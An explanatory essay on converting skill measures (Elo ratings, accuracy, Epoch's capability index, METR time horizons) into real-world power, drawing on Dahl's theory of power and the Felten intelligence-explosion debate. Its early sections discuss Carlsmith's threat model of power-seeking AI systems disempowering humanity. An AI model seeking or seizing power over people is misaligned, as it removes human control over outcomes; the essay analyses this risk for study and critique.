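# How skill measures such as Elo and accuracy translate into real-world power

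## The question, and how an Elo rating works

Skill measures are numbers that rank performers. Chess players have Elo ratings, forecasters have error scores, and AI researchers grade coding systems by the length of the tasks the systems can finish. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, including against opposition. Skill often leads to power, but skill measures are not in units of money or influence, and a higher score brings far more power at some tasks than at others. How skill translates into power matters more now that AI systems outscore the best humans at a growing list of tasks, because some of the best-known arguments about the dangers of AI go from claims about performance to claims about who would win a struggle.

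Chess is the clearest case of great skill that brings almost no power. The strongest programs have been rated hundreds of points above every human player for years, but they own nothing and make no decisions outside the game. The computer scientist Ed Felten discussed this in 2018 in the comments on *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepted that people could make near-perfect chess machines in effectively unlimited numbers, but thought this would make very little difference to human existence. A reader replied that stock-picking is different, because nobody needs an abundance of chess geniuses, but people would copy a machine with a genius for picking stocks until it had displaced the human stock-pickers.

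About money, at least, the reader had a point. A trader need only be slightly more accurate than the market to profit. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if some event happens, and the trader can find contracts at that price that pay off 55 times in 100. Each purchase then earns 5 cents on average, a tenth of the stake, and the trader can put the winnings into the next purchase. Over enough bets a margin that small can make a person rich. An engine that wins a chess game gains a point in a tournament table and cannot stake the point on anything. (Another reader objected that skill at board games does not carry over to stock-picking in the first place, since a chess player sees the whole position and picks from a fixed set of moves. That is a separate doubt, about whether the skill transfers. The trader's case concerns what a skill is worth once somebody has it.)

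### Why the argument for AI risk needs an answer

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Its six premises begin with people being able to build a certain kind of AI system by 2070 and end with such systems taking power from practically everyone, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe. He put the probability of all six premises being true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

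These systems make plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. They also have what Carlsmith calls advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks which when performed at advanced levels grant significant power". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

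Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that plays chess and Go far better than any human, as a genuine planner. But chess is not on the list of tasks, because the definition selects tasks by whether skill at them yields power. This suits Carlsmith's purpose, but it leaves open how anyone would find out which tasks those are, or how much power comes with a given margin over the best human. A system only slightly better than the best human hacker would qualify. Carlsmith acknowledges that the standard is imprecise, that it errs on the side of including systems that might not be very threatening, and that the kinds of performance that yield power can shift as society and technology change.

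The looseness matters more once the discussion moves from whether people will build such systems to whether the systems would win. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a more recent statement of the argument from a careers-advice organisation, treats it as a separate claim that the systems could succeed in disempowering humanity. Carlsmith also treats the move from seeking power to getting it as substantial, because success depends on the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. So a person could accept that AI systems will outscore humans and will seek power, and still want a reason to think that a higher score is enough for them to get it.

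### Power, resources, influence and control

Political scientists have also tried to measure power numerically. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the intuition that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic at a junction does have power, because the cars would otherwise have gone straight on.

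Dahl turned the intuition into a difference between two probabilities:

M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, p2 is the probability that B does it if A does not act, and M (from *Macht*, the German for power) is A's power. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. The professor's threat to fail the student for not reading it raises the chance to 99 in 100, so the professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If a president's televised appeal raised the chance that the Senate would vote for a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, M would be 0.3. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

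A value of M is not much use by itself. Dahl also wanted to know the base of the power (the resources A can draw on), the means by which A uses them, and the scope (the set of B's responses that A can affect). Scope explains much of the chess puzzle. A club player who secretly copied an engine's moves would turn an almost certain loss to the world champion into an almost certain win. That change in probability is close to 1, the maximum for M, but its scope is only the result of one game.

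Dahl looked for a satisfying way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single figure, but found none. For example, a professor can almost always get each of 10 students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought no one could say which of them has more power without first deciding how to compare the two relationships. Like skill, power has no common unit, which makes it hard to convert one into the other at a fixed rate. Any conversion has to be into a specific outcome, such as dollars earned, votes moved, or a game or war won.

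Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably and considered only relations among people. Separating the terms helps in tracing the effects of skill. Resources are money, material, people and computing. Influence is a change in what others believe or do. Control is the ability to settle an outcome whatever others do. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), William Riker's comparison of definitions, includes a precedent for this last meaning, the notion that power is at bottom an ability to restrict outcomes. A donor's money is a resource. If the advertisements it buys persuade some voters to switch sides, the donor has had influence. A shareholder with 51 percent of the votes controls any decision that takes a simple majority, without needing to persuade anyone.

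The returns to skill are how much a given gain in skill increases some outcome. The same gain in the same skill can have high returns for one outcome and none for another.

### What kind of number a score is

We need to know whether a skill measure allows doubling before we can ask what a doubling of skill would bring. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far their numbers can be changed and still be useful.

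On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values matters. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If hardness values of 1, 2 and 3 were replaced with 1, 10 and 500, they would still show which mineral is harder. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Counts of eggs or pennies are also ratio scales.

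Stevens set rules for which statistics each scale permits, and statisticians have disputed them ever since, as Velleman and Wilkinson did in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). Stevens had already conceded that researchers who broke the rules often got fruitful results. The basic caution holds even without the rules. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and averages on such a scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. A pupil who gets 80 marks in a mathematics exam has twice the marks of a pupil who gets 40, but few teachers would conclude that the first pupil has twice the mathematical ability.

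### How an Elo rating works

Chess ratings are a good place to start because their meaning is unusually exact. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the system predicts. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the usual formula is:

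expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If a player is rated 100 points above the opponent, (Rb − Ra)/400 is −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64 percent of the points. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so players rated 1,300 and 1,200 have the same prospects against each other as players rated 2,700 and 2,600.

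The same predictions come out of a second formula, which is often easier to think with. Give each player a strength, s = 10^(R/400). Then:

expected score of A = sa / (sa + sb)

The odds on A, meaning A's expected share of the points divided by B's, are sa/sb. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for many kinds of paired comparisons, including surveys that ask people which of two wines they prefer. The base-10 logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is the rating difference divided by 400. An Elo rating is therefore the logarithm of a strength, scaled so that a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

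| Rating gap | Odds from the formula | Expected score from the formula | Expected score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 92% |
| 665 | 46 to 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 100% |

The last column comes from the official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023). It differs slightly from the formula because FIDE still uses the table that Elo built on the assumption that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula as a close approximation.

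A player's rating changes whenever their results differ from the prediction. FIDE subtracts the expected score from the actual one and multiplies the difference by a factor K, which is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2,400. With K at 10, a player who beats someone with the same rating gains 5 points. Against someone rated 400 points lower, a win adds 0.8 of a point and a loss subtracts 9.2.

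In Stevens's terms, Elo ratings form an interval scale of log-odds. A step of 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 anywhere on the scale. The zero point has no meaning, since FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary and adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A player rated 2,882 is therefore not "twice as good" as one rated 1,441, and the formula makes the higher-rated player a favourite at about 4,000 to 1. Strengths do form a ratio scale. A strength of zero would belong to a player who loses every game, and doubling a player's strength, which adds about 120 Elo points, doubles their odds against every opponent. The two scales make identical predictions, but which better represents skill is disputed.

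A given rating gain adds less to a player's share of game points when the player is already far ahead. A player who gains 100 rating points on an equal opponent goes from 50 to 64 percent of the game points, while one who was already 400 rating points ahead goes from 91 to 95 percent. Both players multiplied their odds by the same factor, but the second already had most of the points.

The Elo model assumes that odds multiply. If A is a 10 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favourite over C, the model makes A a 100 to 1 favourite over C. Real results may not follow this pattern, because one style of play may be awkward for another. Statistical tests have also found that weaker players win more often than Elo's bell curve predicts.

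### The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish

The Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating on record, 2,882, in May 2014. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared it with the July 2021 rating of the free chess program Stockfish, which was 3,547. The gap of 665 points divided by 400 is 1.66, and 10 to the power 1.66 is about 46, so the formula gives odds of 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. Over 47 games, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score one point, perhaps from two draws and 45 losses. Thompson and colleagues write that the best human has about the same chance against Stockfish as a top amateur has against a grandmaster.

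The figure is imprecise because it lies far out on the curve, where small differences in expected score make large differences in odds. FIDE's table gives an expected score of 99 percent for the same gap, which would mean odds of 99 to 1, more than twice as high. The method can't determine the gap when a player scores 100 percent against an opponent, because that player could be 800 points stronger or 8,000. FIDE's regulations therefore treat the gap as indeterminate and enter 800 as a notional value.

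Subtracting one rating from the other is also a problem because Carlsen earned his 2,882 against humans, while engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and a rating has meaning only among players whose results connect them. The chess server Lichess likewise warns its users that ratings exist to predict results and compare players only within one pool. The engine-testing site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess now calls its numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, instead of "Elo", on the ground that no realistic human figure exists for superhuman programs. Its tester fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and rates the other programs relative to it.

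An engine's Elo rating depends on the pool in which it is measured. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), an update from a volunteer group that runs engine tournaments, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on its list for one chess variant and 3,829 on its list for another. If the two ratings were on a single scale, Stockfish 18 would be a favourite against itself at more than 4 to 1. Conditions matter too, because what is called an engine's skill is partly the computing power it has been given. In a 2019 discussion among engine developers, *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), one contributor would have bet on Carlsen against an engine called Minic if it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, but on Minic if it had the hardware of a top engine championship.

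None of this casts doubt on the direction of the gap, which has grown since 2021. The Stockfish project reports that version 19 gains up to 44 points on version 18. Under the Elo formula, a 44-point lead gives an expected score of 56 percent. The project also reports that the new version wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. The first figure makes the improvement sound modest and the second makes it sound large, but both can be true if many pairs are tied.

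A rating predicts how many points a player will score against rated opponents at one particular game, under the conditions in which those opponents earned their ratings. It does this well. But the scale has no true zero and no unit that has meaning outside the game, and no one can tell from a rating of 3,547 whether its holder can earn money or change a vote.

### From score to control

Getting from a score to power takes several steps, and each can fail independently of the others. The score has to amount to an advantage over rivals, the advantage has to bring in resources or influence, and those have to be large enough compared with the other side's to give control.

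Chess is a convenient case because an Elo rating directly measures advantage over rivals, which most skill measures do not. A forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time has no advantage if the market price already reflects everything the forecaster knows, while one who is right 55 percent of the time may have a large advantage if the market price implied 50 percent. Even a large advantage may bring little real-world power. A chess engine's advantage is overwhelming, but the winner gains almost nothing because little that anyone wants depends on who wins. By contrast, a trader with an advantage can earn money from accurate forecasts, and money buys nearly everything else.

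Control is harder to gain, even for the trader. A government can tax or jail a very rich person, and richer rivals can outbid them. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that an AI system that outperforms the best individual humans, even by a wide margin, does not necessarily outperform the best human organisations using the best available technology, which may include other AI systems.

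## Accuracy, benchmark indices and task length as measures of skill

Elo ratings come from contests, but most skills outside games have no opponent to beat. Researchers therefore test AI systems by counting correct answers, combining many tests into one index, or measuring how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete. A one-unit gain means something different on each of these scales, and often something different at the top of a scale than at the bottom.

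### Accuracy and chained errors

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If one image-recognition program improves from 50 to 59 percent accuracy and another from 90 to 99 percent, both gain 9 percentage points. But the first now makes 18 percent fewer errors, and its odds of a right answer are 1.4 times what they were, while the second makes 90 percent fewer errors, and its odds are 11 times what they were.

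Percentage points are the natural unit when each answer is used separately and every mistake does the same harm. A parcel company that loses a dollar on each misread label saves 9 cents per label from any gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy. The error rate matters more when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps (0.99 to the power 100). At 99.9 percent the chance is about 90 percent, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step more than doubles the number of finished tasks.

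| Accuracy per step | Error rate | Log-odds (base 10) | Chance of 100 right steps in a row | Longest chain with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0 | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 90% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4.0 | 99% | about 6,900 steps |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step lets a system complete chains of steps about ten times longer with the same chance of success. It also multiplies the odds of success on each step by about ten, which on the Elo scale would be a gain of 400 points. The estimate of chain length assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody catches a mistake in time to fix it. A programmer who runs tests and repairs what fails can finish long projects even with mediocre reliability per step.

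Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* (2018) that an exponentially falling error rate need not bring exponentially growing benefits. In Felten's model, people get a constant share of cases wrong, while the error rate of AI systems falls until it passes below the human rate and then keeps falling. Whoever makes fewer errors does the work. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one is worth W, and e is the lower of the two error rates, then on average each decision is worth:

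value = R − e × (R − W)

Suppose a right answer is worth a dollar, a wrong one is worth nothing, and people err 8 percent of the time. Each decision is worth 92 cents until machines match that error rate. If the machines' error rate then halves every year, the value rises to 96 cents after one year, 98 after two and 99 after three. Half of the total possible gain comes in the first year. Plotted over a few decades, the value looks like a single step, although the log-odds of a machine answering correctly rise at a nearly steady pace throughout.

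Felten allowed that the real gains would be somewhat larger, since better answers at one task can help with others and people may use a service more once it improves. One reader asked whether a sudden improvement at many tasks would not itself be the kind of event Felten doubted. Another pointed out that people and machines may make different mistakes, in which case it can be useful to look at the cases where they disagree.

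The model also leaves out chained tasks. A system that is 99.9 percent reliable per step finishes most 100-step tasks but almost never finishes one with 10,000 steps. At 99.99 percent, it finishes 37 percent of those. Each further cut in errors can make longer tasks worth attempting, so the benefits can keep growing after fewer errors no longer improve any single short decision. Felten's model fits facial recognition, one of his examples, better than software engineering.

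### Benchmark indices and item response theory

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get almost everything right and their scores no longer separate them. Epoch therefore stitches many benchmarks together into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the log-odds of a right answer depend on the person's ability and the question's difficulty, as the course notes in Michigan Tech's *Item Response Theory* explain. The simplest version is:

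chance of a right answer = logistic(ability − difficulty), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Elo formula with a question as the opponent. A right answer counts as a win for the person and a wrong one as a win for the question, so a question that defeats able people earns a high difficulty. Only the units differ: one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. The ECI treats each whole benchmark as a single question and adds a slope:

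score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Epoch assigns each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit the models' benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A model one unit more capable should score 73 percent, and a model two units more capable should score 88 percent.

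Capability scores differ from Elo ratings because benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent, but a gain of one unit of capability multiplies a model's odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, avoids this in its language tests by using one slope for all questions, which gives a common scale but fits the answers slightly less well. Epoch has less choice because it uses benchmarks that other people built.

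The distances between models on the index also depend on the choice of curve, although a higher benchmark score means a higher capability on any rising curve. On a logistic curve, the step from 90 to 99 percent is about 1.1 times as large as the step from 50 to 90 percent. On a bell-curve model it is 0.8 times as large, and on a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 100 percent much more slowly, it is 9 times as large. The scores alone can't determine which spacing is right, because several curves may fit them about equally well.

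Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, considers this a fairly minor problem for the ECI, since replacing each model's value with its rank gives much the same chart. Lewis worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. By Lewis's estimate, benchmarks published since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Steeper benchmarks focused on reasoning arrived at the same time, so part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Epoch checked the ECI against three other measures and found the same acceleration in two of them, a set of mathematics benchmarks and a time-horizon measure. Lewis suspects that both are similarly distorted but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

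Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, and publishes a chart that converts it into the score a model should get on each benchmark. One more point on the index therefore has a concrete meaning only in terms of test scores.

### Time horizons

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by something outside the test, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite METR used until this autumn, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied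 on an expert's estimate.

AI models then attempt every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = logistic(slope × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With natural logarithms, the formula gives odds of success equal to (h/t) raised to the power of the slope. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has even odds on a 12-hour task and odds of about 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of success, on a task a tenth as long. METR would report 1.2 hours as its 80 percent horizon.

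This is the Elo formula again, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's rating and the logarithm of the task length as the opponent's. The horizon in hours behaves more like a strength, the quantity whose ratio gives the odds. The ECI is logarithmic, like a rating, which largely explains why charts of it show a gentle straight line while charts of time horizons curve steeply upwards. Lewis calls the two kinds of chart "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

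In METR's latest measurements, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

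A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not cover everything a person can do in 27 hours, because METR's testers are skilled but new to each project, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

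In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, so every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, fitted it to the results of 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes in the length of task a model can complete is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

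The values for individual models are also uncertain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Failing easy tasks can even raise a model's estimated horizon. According to a METR (2026) research note on modelling assumptions, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been 9 hours instead of 12 if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so the curve crosses the 50 percent line later.

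The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates for 80 percent reliability are less robust still. According to METR's note on modelling, reasonable alternative curves would raise them by up to 100 percent. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, concludes that METR's figures are roughly ten times too high.

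### The case that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis's larger claim is that none of these scales measures AI capability itself. To get from a score to capability takes two hops:

measurement → thing measured → thing people care about

Judging mathematical ability from a test takes two inferences, first from the marks to skill at answering such questions and then from that skill to mathematical ability. Loose links still allow ranking, because a higher score makes greater ability more likely. But measuring how much better one performer is requires both links to be almost as strict as laws of nature. Lewis gives the example of football. A stopwatch measures a player's running speed on a ratio scale, but footballing ability is not proportional to speed. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than a typical professional or kick the ball ten times harder, yet the earnings and championships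 of the best players can exceed those of the rest by orders of magnitude.

Chess ratings mostly avoid the problem, since being good at chess is close to being good at winning chess games. Still, Lewis hesitates to call an engine infinitely better than people even if it never loses to them, because much of its record comes from not blundering.

Lewis compares the time horizons of two Claude models released about two and a half months apart, Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the comparison may be unfair, since the estimates are noisy and the gain looks smaller on the 80 percent horizon. But any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than in its whole previous history. A bank balance can do this, and nobody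 doubts that the money is real. The example is therefore a good reason not to equate the horizon with capability in the everyday sense, but it doesn't cast doubt on the horizon as a fact about which tasks models can do.

Lewis argues that the exponential growth in task length may come from the human times used to measure it. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, as completion times in psychological tests broadly do, then steady gains in a model's ability will appear as exponential gains in task length. On METR's suite, each extra 6 percent of total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Task length also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's codebase.

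METR had conceded some of this before Lewis wrote. In January, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. The author still stood by the core results, which require only that horizons in hours have grown exponentially, not that capability be measured on a scale with equal intervals. METR reports that an exponential trend fits its original data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's estimates but do not dispute the growth. They point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in the trend.

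According to Lewis, Epoch says in its FAQ that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. The benchmark scores can't establish that the index is linear in either, because its equal spacing comes from the logistic curve.

Some researchers have directly tested how well scores translate into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80 percent horizons extrapolated from ECI values with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as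 long as Google's.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. The amount someone will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, even if nobody can say how much more capable the model is. Lewis finds that the length of the tasks a model can do tracks the measured productivity of programmers only loosely, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may not be twice as valuable, even though employers pay for labour by the hour. But economic figures lag behind the technology, and subsidies distort them. The picture also depends on which figure is used, since the revenue of AI companies has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to see.

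Prices also depend on competition. Stockfish is free, though it plays better chess than any human, and the price of an AI model can fall because a rival model has matched it. Money is a direct measure of resources, but not of influence or control.

### What "twice as fast" means

The choice of scale already has practical consequences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic crosses it when AI plausibly causes overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra judges from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company has already crossed it. METR estimates, partly from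 the ECI, that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Whether progress has become "twice as fast" depends on the scale used to measure it. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the number of hours it gains per month also doubles every 3.6 months, so steady exponential growth measured in hours would repeatedly count as a doubling of pace. Measured in doublings, the same growth has a constant pace. The ECI behaves roughly like a count of doublings, so a doubled pace on the index is a real break from the earlier trend. But if a point near the top of the index represented only half as much capability as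 a point lower down, the acceleration would vanish.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, avoids the problem by asking how much research labour a rise in the ECI brings. Davidson concludes that a moderate recent rise brought a big increase in quality-adjusted labour. That relationship may not hold for the next rise, so researchers will have to keep measuring it as models improve.

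## Should skill be counted in linear or logarithmic terms?

People can count skill on a linear scale, where each added unit is the same amount, or on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is the same amount. In the Elo model, strength is linear and the rating is logarithmic. Whether AI progress has doubled in pace depends on the scale, and a similar dispute arose over computer chess in 2018. Ed Felten argued from Elo ratings that machines that design better machines may improve only slowly, and his readers answered that he had picked the wrong scale.

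### Felten's argument from chess

Felten was replying to a prediction that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Felten's reply, in the second post of CITP's series on the subject, goes as follows:

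1. The inputs to computer chess grew exponentially for more than 30 years. Computing power rose by about 60 percent a year, and Felten thought algorithms had improved in a similar way.
2. Over the same period the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line.
3. Elo is the natural measure of skill at chess, so exponential growth in the inputs brought only linear growth in skill.
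4. Designing machines may be like chess. If it is, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence will bring only linear gains in its ability to design other machines.

Felten then turned the last step into mathematics. If I stands for intelligence, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then in suitable units:

dI/dt = log(I)

Intelligence grows roughly as T log T over time T, which Felten called barely more than linear. Between time 100 and time 1,000, T log T rises about 15-fold, while a straight line rises 10-fold. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to itself, it would grow exponentially.

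Felten found it very plausible that machine design has steeply diminishing returns, but he did not claim to know. He called it a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more can be achieved with extra computing. In his view, people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

He also argued, without relying on chess ratings, that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing power over several decades had not made people ten billion times happier, because they value computing only for what it helps them do. He thought human health, for instance, improves more like a savings account paying 1 percent interest than like computing power.

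### The same games on an exponential scale

Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten accepted the mathematics in Princeton CITP's next post, where he called an exponentiated Elo rating "ExpElo". ExpElo is the strength from the Elo formula and gives the same predictions as the Elo rating. Felten estimated that the best programs had historically gained about 50 Elo points a year, which means their ExpElo grew by 33 percent a year, or doubled about every two and a half years.

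Felten defended Elo as the established convention. Chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Felten saw no reason to switch to a different measure for machines.

The history of the Elo scale shows that nobody chose it to make AI progress look slow, but it doesn't show that equal steps in Elo are equal amounts of anything except log-odds. Classes 200 points wide are convenient for tournaments because a player at the top of any class is about a 3 to 1 favourite over one at the bottom. Organisers can use these classes without deciding whether the step from expert to master represents as much skill as the step from class B to class A.

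One reader, Sami Liedes, rejected both scales, arguing that people can only put players in order, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate isn't evidence of anything. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess but not for tasks with a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

Game records show how often one player beats another as well as who is better. If a program wins ten games for each one it loses, changing the scale doesn't alter that ratio. But we can't tell from the records whether to plot the odds or their logarithm.

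Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line, and exponentiating does the reverse. Felten made this point himself, and it also applies to his equation. If intelligence, I, is measured on a scale like Elo, the corresponding strength, e to the power I, grows roughly like T to the power T, which is faster than any exponential. The same machines would be improving barely faster than linearly on the Elo-like scale and explosively on the strength scale. Until somebody defines a unit of intelligence, we can't use the equation to predict whether there will be an explosion.

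Evidence about returns to skill therefore has to relate two quantities that people can measure independently, such as the number of operations a computer performs and the share of games it wins. The shape of a single curve is not evidence about those returns.

### What ten times the computing power brought

Thompson and colleagues collected this kind of evidence in five fields. In each, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the gain associated with ten times as much computing power.

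| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to the real structure | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

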